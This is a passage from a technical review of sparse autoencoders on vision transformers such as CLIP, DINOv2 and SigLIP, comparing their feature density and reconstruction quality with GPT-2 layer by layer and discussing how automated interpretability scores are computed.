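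The result also depends on the test text. Lieberum and colleagues found that their SAEs did the least damage on formulaic mathematics problems and the most on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They suspect the damage was greatest on the proceedings because they trained the SAEs mostly on English text. Errors from two collections of SAEs are therefore hard to compare unless both were tested on the same text.

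He, Shu and colleagues also tested their SAEs on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 15, the loss rose by 0.090, compared with 0.162 for the original model, but this test used chat conversations instead of the mix of web pages, books and code used for the original. They think the loss rose less because the chat task is more tolerant of errors. The SAEs transferred well at every layer except the last, just before the model's final normalization.

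## CLIP's vision transformer: patches, the CLS token and the comparison with GPT-2

The claim that image models are denser than language models comes from two 2025 papers by Sonia Joseph's group, *Prisma*, which has the longer tables, and *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025). *Steering CLIP's vision transformer* reports that CLIP's spatial tokens have 3 to 14 times as many active features as GPT-2's tokens. The sparsity penalty, L0 and the error all vary in the SAEs behind this claim, whereas developers of recent SAE collections for language models usually fix L0 and let the error vary between layers.

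Both papers study the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32. According to the model page, Joseph (2024), *CLIP-B-32 Sparse Autoencoder x64 vanilla*, the weights are an open version trained on the DataComp dataset, not OpenAI's original. The model splits each image into 49 patches and adds a CLS token, so each layer has 50 vectors per image.

The group trained SAEs with 49,152 features at all twelve layers, mostly on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Some SAEs cover all 50 tokens, and others cover only the spatial tokens or only the CLS token. The TopK SAEs use a $k$ of 64, 128 or 256. For the ReLU SAEs, the group tried penalties from $10^{-12}$ to 1.

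### Where "3 to 14 times" comes from

Joseph and colleagues report an L0 of 300 to 700 for CLIP's spatial tokens and 20 to 50 for GPT-2, using Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2. The ratio between the two could therefore be anywhere from 6 (300/50) to 35 (700/20), which doesn't match the published range of 3 to 14. The published ratios presumably compare the two models layer by layer.

The steering paper also describes language models as about equally sparse across their layers. But GPT-2's L0 rises from 12 to 71 in Bloom's table, so the ratio between CLIP's L0 and GPT-2's depends on which layer is chosen, even if CLIP's L0 is constant.

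A larger problem is that the comparison uses L0 values without matching reconstruction quality. Bloom's SAEs explain between 91% and 99% of the variance, while the range for *Prisma*'s spatial SAEs is much wider. Between layers 9 and 10, where the penalty jumps, the ratio to GPT-2 falls by a factor of ten. *Prisma* offers four possible explanations for the gap.

### Layer profiles at 98% explained variance

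*Prisma*'s ReLU SAEs for all tokens are better for comparing layers, because they explain about 98% of the variance at each of the layers below.

| Layer | L0, average over all tokens | L0, CLS token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,111 | 40 |
| 4 | 2,068 | – |
| 11 | 1,405 | 1,189 |

The CLS token is one of 50 tokens, so the overall average is close to the average for patches. Without the CLS token, the average is about 1,133 active features per patch at layer 0 and 1,409 at layer 11. The patches therefore become denser up to the middle of the model and then somewhat sparser. The CLS token starts as almost the sparsest token in the image and ends nearly as dense as the rest.

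The CLS token's low starting value is unsurprising. After one block, the token has gathered little information about the particular image, so its vector barely varies between images and a few features are enough to represent it. Joseph and colleagues place the change from sparse to rich CLS representations around layers 6 and 7.

The 98% is also an average over all tokens, so an SAE could reconstruct the CLS token much better or worse than the patches without changing that average much.

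### More active features than dimensions

All of *Prisma*'s average counts of active features at 98% are higher than 768, the number of dimensions in the stream, so these codes aren't sparse in any useful sense. An untrained dictionary with two entries per coordinate, one positive and one negative, reconstructs every vector perfectly with at most 768 active features.

The SAEs' own dictionaries also allow sparser reconstructions. Apart from a constant bias, an SAE's reconstruction is a sum of feature directions with positive weights. By Carathéodory's theorem, any such sum in 768 dimensions can be rewritten with positive weights on at most 768 of the same directions. At layer 4, an average of 2,068 features are active, so on average at least 1,300 of them could be dropped and the rest reweighted to give exactly the same output.

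A penalty on activation size should in principle discourage this redundancy, but an SAE's simple encoder can't search for the smallest set of features, and a light penalty does little to favour smaller sets. Many of *Prisma*'s separate spatial and CLS SAEs had almost no penalty, with coefficients as low as $10^{-12}$. Training those SAEs effectively just minimises reconstruction error, so L0 depends largely on how the encoder was initialised and how long it trained.

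### The penalty also changes how the CLS token compares with patches

The steering paper has a table of ReLU SAEs trained with four different penalties on the MLP outputs of layers 0 to 5. These outputs are what each MLP adds to the stream, not the stream itself, but the table shows how much the counts depend on the penalty. The results for layer 5 are below.

| Penalty | Explained variance | L0, all tokens | L0, CLS token | CLS count as a share of the average |
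|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 76.8% | 368 | 31 | 9% |
| 0.00008 | 81.0% | 507 | 40 | 8% |
| 0.00005 | 88.2% | 930 | 93 | 10% |
| 0.00001 | 98.3% | 1,841 | 1,285 | 70% |

Reducing the penalty to a tenth raises the average L0 fivefold and the CLS token's L0 41-fold. The CLS token has about a tenth as many active features as the average token with the three heavier penalties, but nearly as many with the lightest.

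*Prisma*'s profile of the residual stream also comes from SAEs that explain about 98% of the variance, so its steep rise from 40 to 1,189 may be due in large part to the light penalty. The rise itself is probably real, because in the MLP outputs the CLS count increases from 3 at layer 0 to 31 at layer 5 even under the heaviest penalty.

With the penalty fixed at 0.0001, the average L0 rises from 57 at layer 0 to 417 at layer 3, while explained variance falls from 89% to 78%. As in GPT-2 small, no difference in penalty could produce both changes, so the MLP outputs become denser over these layers. After layer 3, L0 and explained variance both fall slightly, so the layers are hard to rank by sparsity.

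### A TopK SAE needs far fewer features

The clearest sign that the ReLU counts are too high comes from the CLS token at layer 11. A ReLU SAE in *Prisma* explains 65% of the token's variance with 386 active features, while a TopK SAE from the same project, documented on Hugging Face, explains 84% with 64 active features.

The TopK SAE's page lists 110 million training images, or about 86 passes through ImageNet, whereas the steering paper describes a single pass. Longer training may explain part of the difference, but fewer than 386 features are enough to reconstruct the CLS token at layer 11 to that quality.

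The same is true of the SAEs that cover more than the CLS token. In October 2024, the Hugging Face user lowlorenz (2024) uploaded a series of SAEs, built with Prisma's code, for the same CLIP architecture. Together with two of Joseph's, they give rough sparsity-fidelity curves for layers 8 to 10. Codes such as "nmmph0xz" in the table identify lowlorenz's SAEs. I take these to be ReLU SAEs because their L0 isn't a round number.

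| Layer | SAE | L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | TopK, steering paper | 64 | 81% |
| 8 | nmmph0xz | 109 | 75.7% |
| 8 | gt4kjw4i | 171 | 79.9% |
| 8 | ozppmheh | 416 | 87.3% |
| 8 | ReLU, Joseph | 511 | 87.6% |
| 9 | TopK, steering paper | 64 | 83% |
| 9 | ReLU, Joseph | 122 | 77.5% |
| 9 | yvksqpxk | 224 | 81.2% |
| 9 | qj5mud1s | 377 | 85.7% |
| 10 | TopK, steering paper | 64 | 82% |
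| 10 | mww35z15 | 278 | 79.1% |
| 10 | qq7tdg5a | 356 | 81.6% |
| 10 | sxta4hew | 981 | 90.6% |

At layer 8, the TopK SAE explains slightly more variance with 64 features than another SAE does with 171. At layer 10, it matches one that uses 356. The other SAEs need roughly three to six times as many features to explain the same variance. The pages for lowlorenz's SAEs don't give the token type, so the comparison may not be exact, but Joseph's layer 9 SAE covers all 50 tokens and also explains less variance than the TopK SAE, despite using nearly twice as many features.

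### Depth in the TopK SAEs

The TopK SAEs in the steering paper, which use 64 features on every token, explain 68% to 83% of the variance at layers 1 to 11. The explained variance falls from 83% at layer 1 to about 70% at layers 2, 3 and 5, then rises to 83% at layer 9 and drops to 78% at layer 11. This suggests that CLIP is densest fairly early and becomes sparser until near the end.

Layer 4 is an exception, at 80%, ten points above both of its neighbours. In *Prisma*'s ReLU profile, the same layer has an L0 of 2,068, well above those of the first and last layers. Uneven training could explain the jump. Model names in Prisma-Multimodal, the group's collection on Hugging Face, appear to end with L0 and the percentage of variance explained, and that percentage differs by up to five points between SAEs with the same layer, data and $k$.

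A larger CLIP model has a smoother version of the same pattern. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal released SAEs for eight of CLIP ViT-L's 24 layers in *CLIP ViT L scope*. According to their post on *a suite of vision sparse autoencoders*, each SAE has 65,536 features and covers all 257 tokens of an image. Explained variance falls from 76% at layer 2 to 64% at layer 8, recovers to 73% at layer 17 and falls again to 68% at layer 22. The dense region is about a third of the way through the model, earlier than in GPT-2 small.

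The loss figures for the TopK SAEs in the steering paper can't be used to check this. The classification loss is 6.762 both with and without the SAE at all eleven layers, even though the SAEs leave up to 32% of the variance unexplained. Assigning equal probability to all 1,000 categories gives a loss of 6.908, so the original model scores barely better than chance by this measure. This is probably because the calculation left out the factor by which CLIP normally multiplies its similarity scores. Without it, even a confident model produces nearly equal probabilities.

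### The centre of the image

Joseph and colleagues averaged L0 separately for each position in the image and found that central patches have more active features than those near the edge. This difference is present at layer 0 and persists through layer 11. They suggest that the centre contains more information, which is plausible for ImageNet, where the subject of a photograph is usually near the middle.

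The SAEs for CLIP ViT-L also support this. Their number of active features is fixed, so a more complicated patch should have a larger reconstruction error instead of a higher L0. According to their Hugging Face page, outer tokens were easier to reconstruct throughout training, presumably because foreground objects tend to be in the middle.

Neither result separates the effect of a patch's content from the effect of its position. Shifting the photographs so that the subject is off-centre would separate them. Vector length may also matter, since a longer vector pushes more features past a ReLU SAE's threshold. Joseph and colleagues attribute the large spread in L0 between spatial tokens to patches with unusually long vectors.

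### Alive features

In CLIP, dead features don't seem to account for much of the variation in L0. The TopK SAE for the CLS token at layer 11 has no dead features, and in the CLIP ViT-L set, fewer than 0.1% are dead at each layer measured. However, Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal list 0.1% of features as active at layer 2, rising to 20% at layer 20 and then dropping to 16% at layer 22. Every token uses a fixed number of features, so this rise can't be in L0 and suggests that the later layers spread their activity over more of the dictionary.

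Counts of alive features are easy to confuse with L0. *Prisma* cites 122,631 features for an SAE associated with Kandinsky, an image generator that works from CLIP's image vectors. This is almost certainly the number of alive features, not the number active on one image. Hugging Face's *clip sae 128* describes that SAE's dictionary as 128 times as wide as its input. If the input has 1,280 dimensions, the dictionary has 163,840 entries, and 122,631 is 75% of them. In a related SAE with 81,920 entries, a similar share of features (74%) were alive, but only about 60 fired on each image on average.

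### Patches and GPT-2 at a similar L0

The steering paper's TopK SAEs allow the fairest comparison with GPT-2 across many layers, because their L0 of 64 is close to Bloom's values for the later layers. The table matches the models by the number of blocks completed, since the two sets of SAEs number their layers differently. The last column is CLIP's unexplained variance divided by GPT-2's.

| Blocks completed | GPT-2 L0 | GPT-2 explained variance | CLIP explained variance, L0 of 64 | Ratio of unexplained variance |
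|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 98.1% | 83% | 8.8 |
| 3 | 26 | 97.0% | 68% | 10.6 |
| 4 | 33 | 95.8% | 70% | 7.1 |
| 5 | 44 | 94.9% | 80% | 3.9 |
| 6 | 50 | 93.9% | 69% | 5.1 |
| 7 | 57 | 93.1% | 78% | 3.2 |
| 8 | 66 | 92.6% | 79% | 2.8 |
| 9 | 71 | 92.1% | 81% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 54 | 91.1% | 83% | 1.9 |
| 11 | 59 | 93.3% | 82% | 2.7 |

CLIP's SAE leaves more variance unexplained than GPT-2's at all ten depths and uses more features at eight of them. The gap is widest in the early layers and narrows later, as GPT-2 becomes denser and CLIP becomes somewhat easier to reconstruct.

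These SAEs cover all tokens, but 49 of every 50 tokens are patches. The layer 10 ReLU SAE for spatial tokens only gives a similar result, explaining 72% of the variance with 89 features, while GPT-2 at the same depth reaches 93% with 59. In Prisma's list of models, the name of the spatial-token SAE ends in "90.03951-72". The first number is close to the table's L0 and the second matches its explained variance, which supports reading the other names in the same way.

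On this reading, the released TopK SAEs for patches alone do better. The listed ones were trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. At layer 10, they explain 85% of the variance with 64 features and 88% to 92% with 128. Faces are much more alike than ImageNet's photographs, so their activations are easier to reconstruct. Even with 128 features, these SAEs fall just short of the 93% explained for GPT-2 at that depth with 64.

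Delisle and Tan's results allow a check in which both SAEs are TopK with $k = 64$. Their SAE for the middle of GPT-2 had only about 3,000 dictionary entries and a content FVU of 14%. At the same depth, CLIP's total FVU is 22% with a dictionary 16 times as large. The gap is smaller than in Bloom's figures, but the GPT-2 SAE is at a large disadvantage in dictionary size and training.

### Patches and GPT-2 at a similar explained variance

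Matching the SAEs on explained variance instead of L0 gives much larger ratios. After one block, GPT-2's SAE explains 98.4% of the variance with 15 features, while CLIP's needs 1,111 features, 75 times as many, to explain about 98%. After eleven blocks, GPT-2's SAE explains 93.3% with 59 features, while lowlorenz's CLIP SAE explains only 90.6% with 981, 17 times as many.

In the published figures after nine blocks, GPT-2 reaches 92% with 71 features, while the best CLIP SAE in the table above reaches 87.6% with 511. If CLIP's error kept falling as it does between an L0 of 171 and 416, CLIP would need about 1,000 features to reach 92%, some 15 times as many as GPT-2.

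These ratios overestimate the difference between the models, because several of the CLIP counts exceed 768 and the TopK results show that much smaller codes exist. GPT-2's counts also come from ReLU SAEs and are probably somewhat inflated, but they are far below the width of its residual stream. A sparsity-fidelity curve for TopK SAEs on ImageNet patches, extending to about 93% explained variance, would give a more useful ratio.

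### The CLS token and GPT-2

The gap with GPT-2 is much smaller for the CLS token. At layer 11, the TopK SAE explains 84% of the CLS token's variance with 64 features, compared with 78% for the SAE that covers all tokens. In GPT-2, 59 features explain 93% of the variance one block earlier, at the last point in Bloom's table. By these figures, the CLS token is sparser than the patches and denser than GPT-2's tokens.

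Evidence from the larger CLIP model makes even that order uncertain. One ReLU SAE for the CLS token in a late layer of CLIP ViT-L explained 86% of the variance with only 26 active features. Bloom's SAEs for the later layers of GPT-2 explain 91% to 93%, but with more than twice as many active features. Without a curve of explained variance against L0 for either model, we can't tell which model's SAEs would explain more variance at an L0 of 26.

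Joseph and colleagues note that the CLS token's L0 in the early layers resembles a language model's. This is a poor comparison, because in those layers the CLS token's vector has barely begun to differ between images, whereas a word's vector already depends on the word.

### What survives, and what still differs

CLIP's patches are denser than GPT-2's tokens at every depth where the published figures allow a comparison. However, the factor of 3 to 14 is not a fixed property of the two models. The same SAEs can give a ratio as high as 75 at one layer and quality level, and the CelebA results are compatible with a ratio only slightly above 2 near the end of the model.

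Some of the remaining differences between the SAEs favour CLIP, so correcting for them would widen the gap. The CLIP dictionaries have twice as many entries as Bloom's, and TopK SAEs reconstruct better than ReLU SAEs at the same L0. ImageNet, with its 1,000 categories, is probably also a narrower sample of images than web text is of language.

Short training can have the opposite effect, making a model look denser than it is. One pass through ImageNet provides about 64 million token vectors, while Bloom's SAEs were trained on 300 million. But some evidence suggests that undertraining isn't the main cause. Joseph's SAE for layer 8 is listed as trained for ten passes, while a checkpoint from lowlorenz's series is labelled with about a million images, which is less than one pass. The two sources report almost the same explained variance at layer 8, and Joseph's SAE uses more features.

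Massive activations are harder to account for. CLIP's unusually long patch vectors inflate its explained variance if they share a direction. The MLP at layer 1 may help create these long vectors. Setting its output to zero raises CLIP's classification loss from 3.4 to 16.3, while doing the same at any of the other five layers in the steering paper's table raises it to between 4.3 and 6.2. This resembles what happens in language models, where early MLPs write massive activations. If CLIP has one dominant direction, its patches are denser relative to GPT-2's tokens than the figures above suggest.

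## Vision transformers trained in other ways: DINO, DINOv2, SigLIP and masked autoencoders

CLIP and GPT-2 differ in architecture, input and training, so comparing them can't show which of these makes CLIP's patches denser. Comparing vision transformers that share an architecture but were trained differently keeps the architecture and the kind of input the same. Researchers usually choose ViT-B, the size of the CLIP model in the previous section. If the density came only from the architecture or from using image patches, every ViT-B should be about as dense as CLIP at the same depth.

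SigLIP learns to match images with captions, as CLIP does, but with a loss computed separately for each image-caption pair. DINO and DINOv2 learn from images alone by self-distillation. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides most of an image's patches and learns to fill in the missing pixels.

### ViSAEBench: how much depends on the backbone

Gohil, Sheng and Feng presented *ViSAEBench* at ICML 2026, which they describe as the first controlled study of SAEs across vision backbones. They trained 60 SAEs on ImageNet activations from five ViT-B backbones, covering four kinds of pretraining, and scored the SAEs on seven metrics. The choice of backbone explained over 90% of the variance on three metrics and over 60% on five. The SAE's settings were the main source of variance on only one metric, reconstruction error.

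Many published results about vision SAEs may therefore reflect the backbone more than the SAE. Reconstruction error, the metric most relevant to sparsity, is the exception, because SAE settings such as the number of active features directly affect it.

The five backbones could also still differ in density. Suppose SAEs on backbone A leave 20% of the variance unexplained with 32 features and 10% with 128, while SAEs on backbone B leave 24% and 12%. The number of features then accounts for 92% of the variance among the four results and the backbone for only 7%, yet B's error is a fifth larger at both feature counts. Testing a wider range of feature counts would shrink the backbone's share further, even with the same backbones.

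Gohil and colleagues also found that reconstruction error and the preservation of performance on downstream tasks "substantially diverge across backbones", with a rank correlation of −0.70. Their wording implies that the backbones with the best reconstructions tend to preserve performance least well, which is what −0.70 means if both rankings run from worst to best. But if they correlated raw error with raw performance, a negative value would mean that the two measures tend to agree. If they used one average per backbone, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance 23% of the time.

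They also found that SAEs with more monosemantic features, meaning features that respond more consistently to one kind of thing, were not better for fine-grained classification, such as telling similar species apart. A feature can respond consistently to birds without helping to distinguish between bird species.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found, as *ViSAEBench* did, that metrics for vision SAEs disagree. Most pairs of metrics were at best moderately correlated. In one example, two SAEs for the same vision transformer and the same bird photographs had sparsity scores of 0.50 and 0.20 but explained nearly the same share of the variance (96% and 95%).

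Some apparent differences between backbones come from how researchers calculate the metric. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared DINOv2 with VideoMAE, a masked autoencoder for video, using SAEs with an L0 of 64. With image similarity computed from each model's own vectors, VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97 for monosemanticity and DINOv2's at most 0.37. With similarity computed from CLIP's vectors, both scored about 0.68. If any of *ViSAEBench*'s metrics measure similarity within each backbone's own space, part of the variance attributed to the backbone could also come from the metric.

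### Masked autoencoders are an outlier, but not necessarily in sparsity

The sharpest difference in *ViSAEBench* was between MAE and the other four backbones. At every SAE setting, features from MAE had no more spatial structure than expected by chance, while those from the others had strong spatial structure. A feature with spatial structure tends to fire on neighbouring patches, such as those covering one animal, rather than on patches scattered across the image.

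*Sparse Groundings*, a benchmark for testing claims about what vision models represent, found a related difference when it compared the information in patches covering an object with that in an equal number of background patches from the same image. On natural photographs, the object patches were more informative than any control in five of the six encoders. In the sixth, MAE, the background patches were more informative than the object patches.

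Neither result shows whether MAE is sparser or denser than the other models. A feature that fires on 10 of an image's 196 patches adds about 0.05 to the average L0, whether those patches cover a dog or are scattered across the image. Two models can therefore have the same L0 and completely different spatial patterns. We would need MAE's sparsity-fidelity curve to tell whether its patches are dense.

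### DINOv2 in the middle and near the output

The clearest L0 figures for these models come from *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026). Li studied whether SAEs trained from different random seeds learn features with the same effects, and also measured each SAE's sparsity. All are ReLU SAEs with the same penalty, trained on 4,000 photographs and tested on another 1,000. Li rescaled each layer's activations to the same average size, as Lieberum and colleagues did for Gemma 2.

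As a control, Li also trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors that had the same covariance as the real activations but contained no sparse features.

| Model | Blocks completed | Dictionary entries | L0 | Unexplained variance | L0, Gaussian control | Unexplained variance, Gaussian control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 6 of 12 | 6,144 | 552 | 10.5% | – | – |
| SigLIP | 11 of 12 | 6,144 | 223 | 9.6% | 819 | 10.6% |
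| DINOv2 | 11 of 12 | 3,072 | 76 | 4.5% | 376 | 7.4% |

The SAE in the middle of DINOv2 uses seven times as many features as the one near the output, yet leaves more than twice as much variance unexplained. A difference in sparsity penalty could not produce both gaps. The SAE near the output also has a smaller dictionary, which should put it at a disadvantage. If these results are taken at face value, DINOv2 becomes much sparser between the two depths.

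The Gaussian controls suggest that the late layers of both models contain sparse structure. SigLIP's control needs almost four times as many features as the real activations and DINOv2's needs five times as many, and both controls still have larger errors. Li trained no control for the middle of DINOv2, so it is unclear how much sparser than noise that layer is.

Li also trained SAEs with fixed random dictionary directions, which could not adapt to the model's features. Their L0 was 1,177 in the middle of DINOv2 and 389 near the output, a threefold gap compared with the sevenfold gap for learned directions. Some of the remaining gap could come from the difference in dictionary size. The rest would come from activations near the output varying mainly along fewer directions, which makes them easier to reconstruct with any dictionary.

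Li's results call for caution mainly because Li used DINOv2-base without registers. Delisle and Tan found that one direction in this model held 96% of the patches' variance after layer 8. Li's rescaling does not reduce that direction's dominance, because it divides every vector in a layer by the same number.

The penalty in Li's SAEs removes an isolated feature weaker than about 1.4% of the typical length of a vector. If one direction held 80% of the variance, the same cutoff would be 3.1% of the typical length of the rest of the vector. Relative to that length, the penalty on ordinary features would be more than twice as strong, so L0 would fall while explained variance stayed high. One layer could then have a lower L0 and a smaller total error than another even if its ordinary features were no sparser.

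In Li's data, that direction can't account for 96% of the variance near the output, because the other directions would then have only 4%, less than the 4.5% left unexplained. But if it accounted for 80%, content FVU would be about 22% instead of 4.5%. The middle layer may also have a dominant direction, so the sevenfold difference could be too large or too small. It needs to be checked using content FVU at both depths.

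L0 was almost identical across random seeds, ranging only from 552 to 554 over five SAEs in the middle of DINOv2. The features were much less reproducible. Li removed one feature at a time, then its closest match in an SAE trained from another seed, and compared the effects on the model's output. The effects were similar for 12% of matched pairs in the middle of the model and 41% near the output, with 6,144 dictionary entries at both depths. A consistent L0 therefore doesn't imply that the SAE has found a unique set of features.

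### Twelve features for a patch and 96 for the CLS token

Other SAEs for the same late layer of DINOv2 use far fewer features. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) trained separate SAEs on patches and on the vector that summarises the whole image. A learned matrix, which they call a bridge, connects the two sets of features, so a feature for a bird can be linked to features for wings and beaks.

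| Model and vector | Dictionary entries | Active features | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, patches | 8,192 | 12 | 0.91 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, final image embedding | 2,048 | 64 | 0.95 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14, patches | 8,192 | 12 | 0.94 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14, CLS token | 3,072 | 96 | 0.97 |

The R² in the table measures how well the SAE reconstructs its input activation vectors, so it is a form of explained variance. It does not measure how well the model classifies images when it runs on the reconstruction. The bridge, which predicts the image-level features from the patch features, has a separate R² of about 0.80 for DINOv2.

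Benou and Riklin Raviv chose $k$ by testing a range of values on CLIP and finding where extra features began to bring little improvement, which was around 12 to 16 for patches and 32 to 64 for the image embedding. They didn't repeat the search for DINOv2, but kept the same proportion of the dictionary active. Since 64 out of 2,048 is one in 32, a dictionary of 3,072 entries gave $k = 96$ for the CLS token. This is eight times the value used for patches, but it doesn't show that the CLS token contains eight times as many features.

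The CLS token's SAE also has a higher R² and a smaller dictionary, so we can't tell from these figures which vector is denser. The CLIP curves are better evidence that an image-level vector benefits from more features than a patch does, perhaps because it has to summarise the whole picture. But CLIP's final embedding is a projection of the CLS token, not a vector in the residual stream.

After eleven blocks of DINOv2, Li's ReLU SAE explains 95.5% of the variance with 76 features, while this TopK SAE explains 94.3% of the variance in the patch tokens with 12. The two also differ in dictionary size, training images and whether they include the CLS token, so the sixfold gap isn't entirely due to the type of SAE. The CLS token in CLIP's last layer is another case where a TopK SAE uses far fewer features at nearly the same layer and reconstruction quality.

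Long vectors may also inflate these R² values if they share a direction. Ro, Choi and Kim (*Beyond Semantics*, 2026) found patches with exceptionally long vectors in the layer of CLIP ViT-B/16 where Benou and Riklin Raviv took their patches. Shifting the image crop by one patch made the long vectors appear in different places even though the patches' pixels were unchanged, so these vectors depend heavily on context.

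### Eight features, but "partly dense"

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used even fewer active features per token. Its SAE has 32,000 dictionary entries and an average L0 of 8, and it explains over 88% of the variance in the output of DINOv2-base with four registers. The SAE covers the CLS token and the registers as well as the patches. The registers hold this model's long vectors, so including them could raise the explained variance unless the vectors were normalized to similar lengths first.

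Despite this low L0, Fel and colleagues call the representation "partly dense rather than strictly sparse" because the activations lack some of the geometry that a sparse code should have. The L0 doesn't contradict this, since they set the number of active SAE features themselves. The superposition theory predicts nearly perpendicular dictionary directions, but the directions they found clustered together and became more similar during training. The patch activations from a single image also formed a smooth, connected set with few dimensions, even after they removed information about position.

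Fel and colleagues hypothesise that each token is a sum of several mixtures, each made from one group of landmarks. A patch might lie near "rabbit" among animals, near "brown" among colours and near "fluffy" among textures, and it could also lie between landmarks in any group. An SAE can approximate such a position with a few dictionary entries, but their number would depend on how finely the dictionary divides the space between landmarks. If the hypothesis is right, L0 can be low even when the representation does not consist of separate features switching on and off.

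### The early CLS token is nearly empty

DINOv2's CLS token, like CLIP's, seems to hold little information in the early layers. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on the CLS token at every layer of a 40-layer DINOv2 and found little feature activity in the earlier layers. They write in the supplement that the early CLS representations "contain no information".

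That claim is stronger than the measurement supports. If the CLS vector varies only slightly between images, the differences can fall below the cutoff that the penalty sets in their ReLU SAEs, so L0 can be close to zero even though the differences are real. Still, a low L0 here means that there is little to represent, whereas a low L0 near the output means that the SAE found a compact description of a vector that carries a lot of information.

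The later layers do have rich CLS vectors. Olson and colleagues checked whether the ImageNet classes each feature fired on matched a category in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. At layer 24, most features fired either on a single class or on many unrelated ones. At layer 36, 90 features exactly matched a category containing several classes, such as whales or woodwind instruments.

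They also compared the final layers of DINOv2 and CLIP by training a classifier on the SAE features. With a mild sparsity penalty, the features from both models classified ImageNet photographs slightly better than the original vectors did. As the penalty increased, CLIP's accuracy fell while DINOv2's changed little. This could mean that DINOv2 represents image classes with fewer features, but it does not show that DINOv2 is sparser at equal reconstruction quality, because the same penalty is effectively stronger for a model with shorter vectors.

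### Do other vision transformers share CLIP's density?

In the middle of the model, DINOv2 looks dense, as CLIP does. After six blocks, Li's SAE explains 89.5% of the variance with an L0 of 552, while Bloom's SAE for GPT-2 explains 93.9% with an L0 of 50. Li's dictionary is a quarter the size of Bloom's and was trained on far less data, which probably accounts for some of the gap, but an elevenfold difference in L0 alongside a larger error is hard to attribute to the SAEs alone. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so if the gap is real, training on image-text pairs is not necessary for a dense middle layer.

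Near the output, vision transformers are no longer clearly denser than language models. After eleven blocks, DINOv2's SAE explains 95.5% of the variance with 76 features, and GPT-2's explains 93.3% with 59. DINOv2 uses more features but has a smaller error, so neither is clearly sparser. Benou and Riklin Raviv's SAE uses twelve features per patch, which would make DINOv2 look sparser than GPT-2, but their TopK SAE has an advantage over Bloom's ReLU SAE. All of these late-layer figures could be considerably worse if the dominant direction were excluded.

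Training seems to matter as well as depth. After the same number of blocks, SigLIP's SAE uses three times as many features as DINOv2's. It also leaves twice as much variance unexplained and has a larger dictionary. SigLIP and DINOv2 are both ViT-B models, so the basic design can't explain the difference. But they were trained on different images and use different patch sizes, so their training objectives are only one possible cause.

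The claim that vision transformers are dense is therefore best supported for patches in the early and middle layers, and only for CLIP and DINOv2. It does not hold for the CLS token in early layers, and near the output, density varies with the model and the SAE. Joseph and colleagues released SAEs for every layer of both CLIP and the original DINO, but comparing raw L0 values would have the same problems as their comparison with GPT-2. A better test would be to train the same TopK SAEs on the patches of CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE at every layer and compare their content FVU.

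## Whether features become easier to interpret with depth

L0 measures how many features are active on a token, but not whether a person could tell what they mean. A layer with ten active features per token could be harder to interpret than one with hundreds, if each of the ten responds to unrelated things and each of the hundreds has an obvious meaning. Researchers often expect sparser features to be clearer, but they have to test that separately.

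### How automated scoring works

An SAE has tens of thousands of features, too many for people to check, so researchers usually ask a language model to do it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used a typical version in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*:

1. Choose 200 features at random, leaving out dead ones.
2. For each feature, collect up to 15 of the passages that activate it most strongly.
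3. Ask GPT-4o-mini for a short description of what these passages have in common.
4. Put together a test set of 50 passages that activate the feature, strongly or weakly, and 50 random ones that don't.
5. Give GPT-4o-mini only the description and ask it to predict which test passages activate the feature.

The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5. Other tests differ mainly in the last step.

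| Test | Task for the scoring model |
|---|---|
| Detection | Decide which passages contain tokens that activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature |
| Simulation | Predict how strongly each token activates the feature |
| Sorting | Look at strong examples of two features, then assign a new example to the right one |
| Direct rating | Rate how clear the pattern in the strongest examples is |

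Anthropic's sorting test needs no written description of a feature, which is useful for images, whose features can be hard to put into words. However, the score depends on how the researchers choose the pairs of features, because a feature for cats is easy to tell apart from one for trucks even if both are a little muddled.

Scores from balanced test sets can also make descriptions look more precise than they are. Suppose a description scores 0.95 because it correctly classifies 95% of the passages that activate a feature and 95% of those that don't. If the feature fires on only one passage in 1,000, about 98% of the passages that fit the description will not activate it. Two layers can therefore get the same score even when descriptions are much less precise in the layer whose features fire less often.

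### Sparser features are not always clearer

He, Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 768 SAE features from layers 7, 15 and 23 of Llama 3.1 8B on a scale from 1 to 5. Half came from TopK SAEs with an L0 of about 50, and half from ReLU SAEs with an L0 of about 150. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two types of SAE. A manual check found no clear meaning in about 10% of features.

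GPT-4o rated each feature using only its 20 strongest examples. The ReLU features might have looked less clear if the ratings had also covered weak activations. He, Shu and colleagues used the ratings to compare types of SAE, not layers.

Sparsity does seem to help interpretability when researchers build it into the model. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a model that keeps only its most active neurons on had an average neuron interpretability score of 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an equally wide model without this restriction. These scores are for neurons rather than SAE features, and Bricken and colleagues found that neurons could fire very sparsely and still respond to unrelated things.

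In *CLIP-Scope?*, Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal used the sorting test to compare layers in the CLIP ViT-L suite. They report that layer 20 of 24 seemed the most monosemantic and that its features also fired most often. Because these are TopK SAEs, the frequent firing can't mean that layer 20 had a higher L0, so the result may not be the direct counterexample it appears to be to the idea that sparser features are clearer.

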